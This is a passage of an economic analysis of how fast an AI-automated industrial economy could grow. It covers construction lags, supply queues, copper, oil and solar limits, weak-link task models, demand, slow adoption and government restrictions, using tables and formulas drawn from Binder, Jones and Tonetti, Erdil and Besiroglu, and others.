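His faster scenarios depend much more on that assumption. If the average lag were a year instead of 11 weeks, his rate of 1.28 for methods suited to cheap labour would fall to about 0.78 by the formula, and the doubling time would rise from six and a half months to nearly 11. Doubling every four to eight months requires both new production methods and construction at record speed throughout the economy.

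Lags in building plants and equipment delay the shift from today's economy by longer than the lags themselves. Binder's model of 71 industries gives these times for the first doubling of electricity and other utilities when plants run round the clock.

| Lag on all new capital | No limit on reinvestment | At most 50% of output reinvested | At most 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
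| 6 months | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 5.8 years | 6.7 years |

A one-year lag adds about three years, probably because the projects come in sequence. Industry has to build more machine works and steelworks before it can equip many new power stations, and it waits out the lag at each step. The lag slows later doublings less. If reinvestment is unlimited, the second doubling takes 2.2 years with a one-year lag and 1.4 years without one.

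### Whether queues can be left out

A buyer's lead time includes the wait in the supplier's order queue as well as the time it takes to make the item, and for some equipment it is much longer than the production time alone. Binder counts only production time, arguing that backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers show how many orders are waiting, not how long production takes.

| Equipment | Time to make | Lead time |
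|---|---|---|
| Standard machinery | 1–3 weeks | Weeks |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine | 4–5 months | 12–18 months |
| Large power transformer | 3 months | Several years |
| Aircraft | 9–12 months | Several years |
| Ship | 12 months | Several years |

There is a good case for leaving queues out of the maximum growth rate. A transformer on order uses no copper or steel until work on it starts, so other industries can use those materials in the meantime, and its buyer has paid a deposit at most. In an economy that grows at a steady, predictable pace, transformer makers can also expand ahead of demand, so no long queue needs to form. Binder's model of the changeover already limits each industry's output to what its plants can produce, so adding the queue would partly count the same shortage twice.

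But the model groups transformers with household appliances, and gas turbines with tractors. The queues for transformers and turbines are evidence of shortages that the model can't represent, so leaving out the queues means ignoring the shortages entirely.

A late part can also idle everything that depends on it. Without a transformer, a new factory's buildings, machines and robots sit idle, even though the transformer may be a tiny part of the cost. Suppose four-fifths of new capital waits half a year and the other fifth waits three years because of missing parts or power connections. With a at 0.79, the economy's doubling time rises from 1.2 years to about 1.3. Good planners would avoid some of this idle time by ordering transformers first and starting the building later.

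Such shortages are normal when demand surges. In 2023, AI companies wanted and could afford far more H100 chips than Nvidia could supply, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC lacked capacity for one production step, packaging the chips with their memory. McKinsey reported that buyers waited up to 11 months for a server, until TSMC had added capacity faster than it ever had before.

Data centres have since caused shortages of memory chips and gas turbines too, and in 2026 these are proving harder to end. Memory makers can't add much output without upgrading or building a factory, which Epoch estimates takes two to five years for chip factories. Suppliers in both industries have also had booms that ended in gluts, so they have a reason to expand cautiously.

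A queue can persist even after a manufacturer expands to meet demand. If a company makes 100 turbines a year when orders jump to 200 a year, and a second plant that doubles its output takes two years to open, 200 orders will be waiting by then. A new customer will still wait a year, and if orders stay at 200 a year, the queue won't shrink unless the company builds more capacity than those orders require. If orders instead double every year, they will have quadrupled by the time a new plant opens, so the company would have to build for four times its current orders to keep up.

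Binder's planner would do that. Real suppliers would do so only if they believed in the boom or someone else carried the risk, as the American government did for aircraft makers during the war. AI could help them forecast and expand, but it couldn't guarantee their sales. So it is reasonable to leave queues out of estimates of the growth rate the economy could eventually reach, but not out of estimates of the first doubling, when shortages would be worst.

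### Doubling times at ordinary building speeds

The formula makes it easy to replace record build times with ordinary ones. The table's first column of doubling times uses a rate of 0.79. The second uses 0.51, Binder's rate if plants run only as much as they do now and mining and energy become more expensive.

| Building time assumed | Average lag | Doubling time, a = 0.79 | Doubling time, a = 0.51 |
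|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year, usual in China | 6 months | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 years, usual in Western countries | 1 year | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 years, then a year idle | 2 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |

The longer lags are somewhat pessimistic because they apply to all capital, and making and installing most machines takes much less time than putting up a building. In his 2026 essay, Binder says the economy would double in "well under two years" with construction lags included. That holds in both columns at ordinary Chinese speeds, but at Western speeds only if plants run round the clock.

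Slow construction alone could not bring growth back down to near its present pace. For the economy to take five years to double, the average lag would have to be more than 12 years if a is 0.79, or about nine years if a is 0.51. Few things take that long to build, and people would build other things if speed mattered.

The lag affects the first doubling more. Binder finds that the time this doubling takes rises roughly in proportion to the lag. If that continued beyond the one-year lag in his table, the first doubling would take about nine years with a two-year lag, even with round-the-clock operation. Western countries could face a lag that long if they kept their present building times and new plants then sat idle waiting for transformers or grid connections. At ordinary Chinese building speeds, with an average lag of six months to a year, the same model gives a first doubling of four to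 six years.

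## Whether materials and energy would run short

Miners usually take the richest deposits first, so each doubling of the economy would rely on poorer ore and deeper wells than the last. Poorer deposits need more equipment per tonne, which lowers the self-reproduction rate. The total size of the deposits also limits how large the economy can become, and an economy that doubles every year or two would reach that limit quickly.

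Poorer ore slows growth in the machine-and-steel economy. Suppose a tenth of the equipment used to make each tonne of steel is at the iron mine. If poorer ore doubles the equipment needed there, the economy needs 2.1 machines in use for every machine it makes in a year, instead of 2, and growth falls from 0.40 a year to 0.38. If the mine needs ten times the original equipment, growth falls to 0.24.

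Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the same change for American mining, starting from a growth rate of 0.79. The table gives the growth rate when mining capital per tonne rises by each factor.

| Kind of mining affected | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
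| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

If all mining needed ten times as much capital for the same output, the doubling time would lengthen from about 11 months to 2.2 years. Oil and gas account for most of this increase because they use far more capital than other kinds of mining. For metals, Binder expects capital needs to rise much less over the first several doublings, to about two to three times today's level for copper and similar metals and 1.5 times for iron. Together these increases would lower the growth rate by only 0.02. The estimate includes only the extra capital, though poorer ore also takes more energy per tonne. It also assumes that metal is always available at some price, which is doubtful for copper.

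### Copper

The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today, so miners now process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that halving the grade doubles the mining capital needed, because miners must dig and crush twice as much rock. Smelting costs stay the same, since mills first concentrate all ore to a standard purity. The evidence roughly supports this rule. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises energy use across the whole supply chain by about half, while Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found a steeper increase for mining and milling alone.

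Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Binder therefore assumes that doubling the economy means mining that much again.

| Size of economy | New copper needed | Grade of the poorest ore used | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

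There looks to be enough copper for the economy to double once. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, puts world reserves, the copper worth mining at present, at 980 million tonnes. The Survey's latest assessment found about 500 million more tonnes in known deposits and estimated that 3.5 billion tonnes remain undiscovered. An economy five times today's size would need about two-thirds of all this copper, and one ten times today's size would need more than all of it.

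Ordinary processing would also fail before the economy had grown tenfold. Mills crush the ore and separate the copper-bearing grains, which is practical down to a grade of about 0.2 percent. Skinner (1976) argued that below about 0.1 percent there are hardly any such grains. The copper atoms are held inside the crystals of common rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his figures probably stop being reliable once the economy is ten times its current size.

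Aluminium makes a copper shortage much less serious. It conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same thickness but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times larger. The switch would need hardly any additional energy, even though aluminium takes a lot of electricity to make. Half a kilogram of aluminium takes 38 megajoules to produce, and the kilogram of copper it replaces takes 37, according to the figures in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is plentiful.

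Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Dysprosium keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, but it occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. Miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted and store or discard the rest. Binder estimates that mining capital per tonne would rise fourfold in an economy five times today's size. Manufacturers could use ferrite magnets instead, but these are only about a tenth as powerful. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Electronics makers would have to use much less gold long before that.

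### Whether mines could open in time

Copper supply depends on how fast mines can extract the metal, as well as on how much is in the ground. Doubling the world's capital in four years would take 200 million tonnes of copper a year, nearly nine times what mines produce now. An industrial build-out would need less, because it would not copy every house and car. Electrical products and industrial machinery account for 30 percent of American copper use, according to Flanagan. If that share applies to the world's stock of copper, doubling only the copper in these uses in four years would take 60 million tonnes a year, or 2.6 times current mine production.

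Recent output gives little sign that mines can respond quickly to higher prices. World production was 23 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025, although the London price rose by about 6 percent. American production fell by 5 percent, partly because of poorer ore. But one flat year is weak evidence, because an industrial explosion would create a far stronger incentive than a 6 percent price rise.

Existing mines have little spare capacity. American mines already run at 85 percent of capacity, so full use would raise output by only 18 percent. Longer operating hours would also add less than Binder assumes in his most optimistic case, in which everything runs 168 hours a week. He assumes that mines now operate for 46 hours a week, but that is the length of a miner's working week, and a mine with several crews runs for much longer.

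New mines would therefore have to supply most of the increase, and they face the same permitting and construction delays as other large projects. Robots could dig around the clock, and manufacturers could switch to aluminium while they waited for copper. Slow mine openings seem more likely to lengthen the first doubling than to limit later growth, because investors would have years to open more mines once demand was clear.

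### Oil, gas and coal

Binder considers oil the one resource that would run short. Producers have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. He estimates that a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. Quadrupling that capital would mean building the same amount three more times, which would use all the remaining oil. This matches his statement in Part 1 that two doublings would largely exhaust reserves.

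The estimate in the appendix to Part 1 is more pessimistic because it includes the oil people would burn in the meantime for transport, heating and other uses. It puts the total for the first doubling at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. If later growth needed oil in the same proportion, supplies would run out when the economy was about 2.5 to 3 times its present size, before the second doubling was complete. The speed of extraction could be a problem even sooner, because using 700 to 1,000 billion barrels in four years would require five to seven times today's output.

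A commenter on Part 1 gave reasons to expect oil to last longer. Making steel and electricity depends more on other fuels, so the share of oil that went into capital may be less than a third. Some companies also already turn coal or natural gas into oil commercially. Binder replied that his figures describe today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist.

Gas and coal could last much longer. The world has used about 150 trillion cubic metres of gas, and 790 trillion remain. Binder estimates that growing the economy to ten times today's size would take 675 trillion. He sees no geological limit on coal at any plausible size of economy, though burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Competition to grow quickly would still give people a reason to burn both. Even if oil and gas needed five times as much capital, fossil fuels would allow a growth rate of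 0.58 a year, faster than nuclear power or solar power with storage.

### Running on electricity

To estimate growth without fossil fuels, Binder replaces all power stations with a single technology and all other fuel use with electricity. He takes costs from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The table gives yearly growth rates, assuming round-the-clock operation and no construction lags.

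| Source of electricity | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with 4 hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The row for solar without storage is misleading because factories would also run at night. Four hours of batteries is also too little for a reliable supply, as a commenter pointed out and Binder agreed. The first four hours raise 1/g, a rough measure of how much capital the economy needs, from about 1.5 to 2.2 at 2030 costs. If each further four hours added the same amount, twelve hours of storage would reduce growth to about 0.27 per year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. A grid that combined solar with wind, nuclear or some gas would need fewer batteries.

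Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. This ratio is reasonable for engines, which waste most of their fuel as heat. It looks too high for furnaces and kilns, which are meant to produce heat, and a fast-growing economy would have many of them.

Switching to electricity would therefore slow growth by more than Part 1's main estimate allows. That estimate, 0.59 a year, accounts for poorer ore and the move away from fossil fuels by doubling mining capital, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 before construction lags. Solar with four hours of storage lowers it to 0.45. An average construction lag of half a year lowers it further to about 0.37, a doubling time of 1.9 years. This is consistent with the claim in Binder's 2026 essay that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

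Electrification also removes most of the benefit of better production methods elsewhere. Part 4 assumes a leaner economy that no longer buys things for human staff, which could grow at 1.15 a year with fossil fuels. With solar panels, its growth rate falls to 0.48. The solar power industry would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, compared with about a month for makers of machine tools. Doubling every four to eight months would therefore require either fossil fuels or solar power that needs much less capital. (Part 1 gives 0.61 for solar at 2023 costs even though its economy is less lean, so the two calculations must treat solar differently, and neither is precise.)

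Recent cost trends suggest that the 2030 projections are not too optimistic. Energy Central reported in 2025 that the costs of solar power and battery storage had both fallen by around 90 percent in a decade, which means halving about every three years, and that solar costs could fall by nearly another 10 percent by 2035. According to Scientific American's *AI's Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, prices of solar panels fell by about 20 percent each time installed capacity doubled. At that rate, prices fall by 10 percent when capacity grows by about 40 percent, so an economy that was building solar power quickly would see that fall well before 2035. But lower prices speed up physical growth only if they reflect less material and equipment per panel, rather than lower profits for manufacturers.

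Nuclear power's small advantage over solar with storage would probably disappear if construction time were included. *Solar + Storage*, by the American solar industry's trade association, SEIA, gives average US development times of 1.4 years for solar, 1.7 for batteries and 15.3 for nuclear. SEIA has an interest in favoring solar, but even the quickly built Chinese reactor at Fuqing took more than five years.

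### How many doublings are possible

The size of a resource has surprisingly little effect on how long it lasts in a fast-growing economy. The Standard, a New Zealand website, divides an older estimate of copper reserves by yearly demand and gets 31 years' supply, then points out that nobody expects demand to stay constant. If yearly use starts at Q and grows at rate g, a resource of size R lasts

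t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·R/Q) years.

With Flanagan's newer figures, copper reserves would last 43 years at today's rate of mining but only about five if mining doubled every year. Including all undiscovered copper would increase the supply fivefold but add just over two years at that growth rate.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a conference abstract, makes a similar argument about energy, and rightly says that the exact size of coal, oil, gas and uranium resources hardly matters. But it overstates the effect of AI when it says that raising growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year could turn "multi-millennial expansion timelines into decades". By its own rule, time to depletion is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a growth rate five times as high would cut that time only to a fifth.

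The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the resources now in use could not support 30 times today's GDP without profound changes. The figures for oil and copper support this, and suggest that the changes would have to start well before the economy reached that size. But thirtyfold growth is nearly five doublings, so the objection applies much more to how large the economy could get than to how fast it could grow until then.

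People who doubt that resources limit growth usually cite failed predictions of scarcity. Freethink's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* cites Malthus, who worried about land just as industry was making it less important, and the economist William Stanley Jevons, who feared in 1865 that Britain would exhaust its coal. This history is a good reason to expect substitutes, but those economies had decades to develop and adopt them. An economy that doubled every year would have to replace oil within about two years and much of its copper soon afterwards. Substitutes such as aluminium wiring and solar panels already exist, but the economy would have to produce enough of them in time.

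Pollution could stop growth before any material ran out. Burning coal and gas would release carbon dioxide, and mining 800 million tonnes of copper from ore that is 0.37 percent copper would leave more than 200 billion tonnes of waste rock. How much pollution people would accept is a political question, and growth could continue for several doublings if governments allowed the pollution.

Land sets a firmer limit on solar power. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Part 4 describes panels that could turn this into 40 watts of electricity. Covering all 150 million square kilometres of the world's land with them would produce about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. That would allow a little over eight doublings, or about 17 years of growth at one every two years. Using a tenth of the land would allow five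 doublings. Most land gets less sun than the best sites, which would lower these numbers, while more efficient use of energy would raise them.

Nuclear power needs far less land than solar power but adds heat to the planet, whereas solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Reactors that released another 6,000 terawatts would add 5 percent to that, enough to warm the planet by several degrees. Switching to nuclear power would therefore not allow many more doublings.

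## Tasks left to people, demand and political limits

An economy with enough copper and electricity to double several times could still stall if people had to do some of the work, if nobody wanted the output, or if governments forbade the expansion. Economists who expect AI to raise growth only slowly mostly emphasize the work people would still do.

### Weak links

Economists use the terms "O-ring theory" and "weak links" for the idea that the worst step in a process limits the result. The first term refers to the rubber seal, or O-ring, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desk computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as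 productive, because the work required more than computing.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. If σ is zero, they need the two tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and axles. At any value below one, no amount of one task can fully make up for a lack of the other.

Suppose a product takes two equally important tasks, with machines doing an amount M of one and people doing an amount H of the other. Output is

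Y = (½·M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

which becomes √(M·H) when σ is one. The table holds H at 1 and shows what happens to output as machines do more.

| Machine work | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machine work doesn't quite double output. The human task becomes more expensive relative to the machine task, and its share of total cost rises from 50 to 91 percent when machine work grows tenfold. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves least and the growth of the whole economy slows towards the growth of that part.

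Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this idea to model the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, with σ set to 0.3. In their model, if AI could do half of all paid work in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth. If machines could never do 5 percent of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient through the night.

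This model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving relative to workers at the rate typical of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead follows the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change. Commentators have also quoted very different numbers from the paper. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites 4 percent more output by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, cites growth of 13 percent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent because he expects automation sooner than Jones assumes.

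The data behind the model are also weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement." They find that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder about full automation, since growth in their model also explodes once machines can do every task, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This is mainly a reason to expect premise 1 to come true late.

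Another difference is that Jones and Tonetti's economy makes a single product, which people can consume, invest or spend on research. A shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore holds back the supply of excavators. In Binder's tables, excavators depend only on what goes into making them, so he dismisses doctors, lawyers and babysitters as irrelevant to the growth rate. He seems right about babysitters, because robots don't need childcare. But factories need wiring, so electricians' work could hold back growth in both models.

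### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

A forecast of this kind multiplies the share of work that AI takes over by the percentage cost saving on that work. If AI takes over 5 percent of all work and cuts its cost by 20 percent, the total gain is 1 percent. If it takes over all work at the same saving, the gain is 20 percent. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed that AI would keep its 2023 abilities for ten years.

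Even a 20 percent gain would happen only once, because the multiplication measures how much cheaper existing production becomes. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore evidence about whether full automation is near, not about how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that production can keep growing even if some tasks are hard to automate. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it. Production could then grow twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings, before it ran short of workers, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

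Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give formulas that show what this reply assumes. Suppose people must still do a fraction f of all tasks, and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest. If workers stay where they are, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)).

If all the freed workers move to the fraction f of tasks still left to people, each of those tasks gets 1/f times as many workers, so the gain is 1/f times as large. The table applies this to the case where one task in twenty is left to people.

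| σ | Workers stay put | All freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | About 1,100 times | About 22,000 times |

Binder's twentyfold gain assumes no substitution (σ = 0), which is the most pessimistic case. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, though tasks could be harder to substitute for one another. The largest gains in the table are not forecasts, because no economy could do unlimited amounts of any task and materials would run short long before output had grown a thousandfold.

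Binder is much more optimistic about workers because he assumes that all freed workers can switch to the remaining tasks. If only a share m of them can learn those tasks, and σ is zero, output can grow by a factor of 1 + m·(1−f)/f.

| Share of work left to people | All can switch | Half can switch | A tenth can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 10.5 times | 2.9 times |
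| 1% | 100 times | 50 times | 11 times |

If people still had to do 5 percent of the work, and only a tenth of the workers freed by automation could do it, the economy could double only one and a half times before it ran short of workers.

Moving workers would be easy at first. The first doubling would raise the share of people doing the remaining tasks from 5 to 10 percent over four years or more. American airframe makers increased their workforce 16-fold in three years during the Second World War, and AI could train and direct new recruits, as Davidson and Hadshar envisage. But each doubling would require twice as many people to move as the one before, in less time. The fourth would have to raise the share from 40 to 80 percent in perhaps two years. In today's American labour force of about 165 million, 66 million people would have to change jobs, compared with the nearly ten million who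 joined the armed forces in three years of war. Binder's reply is therefore convincing for the first two or three doublings but doubtful for the last one or two, unless engineers have automated more of the work by then.

Human-level AI would by definition have the knowledge of the best-trained engineer, so the tasks left to people would mostly be ones that need hands, such as routing a wire harness or finding a connector by touch. Many people could learn such work in months with an AI watching and advising them, which makes a shortage of rare skills less likely to limit production. But some manual skills take years to acquire, and only a few thousand people may have them.

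Those few could matter a great deal if they make an essential part of a machine. In the machine-and-steel economy, suppose each machine needs one part that only trained fitters can finish, and the number of fitters grows by 5 percent a year. Once the fitters are fully busy, machine output grows by 5 percent a year instead of 40, even though they do a tiny fraction of all work. An average of one task in twenty doesn't show whether such a part exists. Binder guesses that today's robots would fail at only a few percent of industrial tasks, but the effect on growth depends on which tasks those are.

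Engineers would have strong reasons to work around a part like that. They could redesign the machine, accept a cruder version or build special equipment to finish the part. A single manual skill therefore seems more likely to delay growth for some years than to stop it, but such delays would be most common during the first doubling.

### How likely the obstacles are to block growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year (doubling in 2.6 years or less). They roughly estimated how likely each argument was to be the reason such growth doesn't happen. Six of the nine are relevant to physical production.

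| Argument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input can't grow fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads too slowly | 10–33% |
| People can't trust AI to do what they want | 10–33% |
| People prefer things done by people | 1–10% |
| Physics limits output | 1–10% |

Two of the other arguments are that research may be harder than expected and that statistics may miss the growth. Neither applies to Binder's calculation, which assumes no research and counts physical output. The last argument is that computers, cars and electricity never sped up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies could replace workers in general, so labour stayed scarce.

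If each of the four larger risks had an independent 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is lower because the risks are related. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it would help overcome all of them. Although they are sympathetic to the idea of explosive growth, they judged in 2023 that it was only about as likely as not if human-level AI arrives this century. They also considered anyone who put the chance below 20 percent unreasonably sceptical.

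If people didn't trust machines' work, they would have to check it, which would limit output in much the same way as tasks that machines can't do. If a quarter of all tasks stayed with people for this reason and σ were one-third, output could rise at most eightfold, even if every freed worker moved to those tasks. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, it could rise at most fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth, although they consider both assumptions pessimistic.

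Jones and Tonetti mention studies, including work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which find that explosive growth is possible if AI automates both research and the production of goods. Binder's calculation requires automating only the production of goods.

### Who would buy the output

Demand could keep up with output even if robots replaced workers, because every dollar of sales becomes somebody's income, whether as wages, profit, rent or interest. Automation would shift this income from workers to owners, so the owners would have to spend it for demand to keep up.

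They could spend it on more factories. The machine-and-steel economy has no consumers, yet it grows by 40 percent a year because workshops and steelworks buy every machine. Investors can continue this as long as they expect others to keep investing.

But this kind of demand is fragile. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 60 percent a year and another 10 percent wear out. Machine makers then sell 70 new machines a year for every 100 in use. If investors decide they have enough machines, orders drop to the 10 that replace worn-out ones, a fall of 86 percent. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 percent, the same decision would cut orders by only 23 percent. A fast-growing economy could therefore suffer a far worse slump than today's economy would if investors lost confidence. Binder expects rivalry between firms and countries to keep reinvestment high, which would make such a loss less likely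 but could also encourage overbuilding.

If people could afford the goods, investors would be right to expect sales for quite a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings, not counting new products. Most of the world's people are poor, so whether they could buy these goods would depend on who owned the machines and how much governments redistributed. Governments could also buy weapons or infrastructure on a large scale.

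A preference for human teachers, therapists or athletes would do little to slow factories. Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on human workers for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. If σ is 0.7, the formula that assumes freed workers move to the remaining tasks still allows GDP to rise more than a thousandfold. They add that even if such preferences held GDP down, energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively.

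### Slow adoption

New technologies usually spread slowly, because firms have to reorganize around them. Binder thinks human-level AI would spread faster, since hiring it would be more like taking on skilled workers than like adopting the car or the train. He notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That is good evidence about software, which anyone with a computer can try within minutes, but weak evidence about robots, which a firm has to buy, install and fit into its production.

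The average speed of adoption may not matter much, though. In Binder's two-part model, a few investors who divert 0.1 percent of output into an automated sector can double total output in about twelve years, even if no other firm changes. Slow adoption would block growth only if it also affected the suppliers and builders these investors needed.

Adoption would have to take a very long time to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising ten-thousandfold over 80 years, which is about 12 percent a year, or a doubling every six years. They consider an 80-year delay implausible and think adoption would likely take 30 to 40 years at the slowest.

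Steady automation would also produce uneven growth, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose σ = 0.5, machines do unlimited amounts of every automated task, and all freed workers move to the remaining tasks. When people still do half of all tasks, automating another 1 percent of all tasks raises output by 4 percent. When people do 10 percent, the same step raises output by 23 percent, and going from 2 to 1 percent quadruples output. Slow growth in the early years of automation is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

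### Whether governments would allow it

Binder argues for premise 5 by saying that companies could build an automated economy almost anywhere, so competition would lead some country to allow it. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In his interview with Moorhouse, Binder says output could double annually even under heavy regulation. The 2017 data include the cost of complying with the rules of that time, but not the cost of future rules.

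A law can create a weak link that engineers can't remove. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments might require human supervision of AI in courts and hospitals, restrict large training runs, or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers. If a safety law required a person to approve one industrial task in twenty, Binder's twentyfold limit would apply until the law changed, even if engineers learned to automate the last tasks, as he expects them to eventually.

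History offers some support for Binder. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports to keep its industrial methods from rivals. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a sign that technologies with large economic gains are hard to restrict. But England kept using the machines itself and only tried to keep them from other countries, so the case shows little about whether a country can limit its own use of a technology.

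Nuclear power is a better example of self-restraint. Many governments have restricted it heavily, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although other European countries kept theirs. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because they gave a large military advantage. Most countries have still never built nuclear weapons, so restraint is common even when the stakes are high. But a few have, and an industrial explosion needs only one willing country with enough industry.

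Germany could give up nuclear reactors because it had other sources of electricity, so it lost far less than a country would lose by falling behind in an industrial explosion. If a country refused robots while a rival of equal size doubled its output every two years, it would have a quarter of the rival's output after four years. No past case of restraint involved a loss like that, so Binder's argument is strong for countries of similar size, such as the United States and China.

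The argument is weaker for small countries. A permissive country with 1 percent of the combined output of the countries that abstain would have to double its output 6.6 times to match them. If its first doubling took five years and each later one took two, it would need about 16 years, even if the others didn't grow. It would also have to import chips, precision gears and machine tools at the start, and a handful of countries make most of these. If the main industrial countries agreed to hold back, they could delay the rest of the world for years by refusing to sell this equipment. Binder is right that they would have to keep refusing indefinitely, but ten or twenty years would still be a long delay.

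Governments can also act quickly. Binder mentions that the United States put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The controls were temporary, which fits his view that restrictions tend not to last.

Countries would probably differ in how much industrial expansion they allowed. In their Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage, and whether one could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial race that followed. An authoritarian government can override local objections to mines and power lines. Tesla built faster in Shanghai than in Germany, which suggests that this power matters, though such a government could also stop an expansion that threatened its control.

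Unless using AI benefits countries, competition gives them no reason to allow it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI might be so unsafe that it would harm its users more than it benefited them. Companies and governments would then hold back out of self-interest, even without a treaty, and a rival that went ahead would harm itself.

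## Whether growth would speed up without superhuman AI

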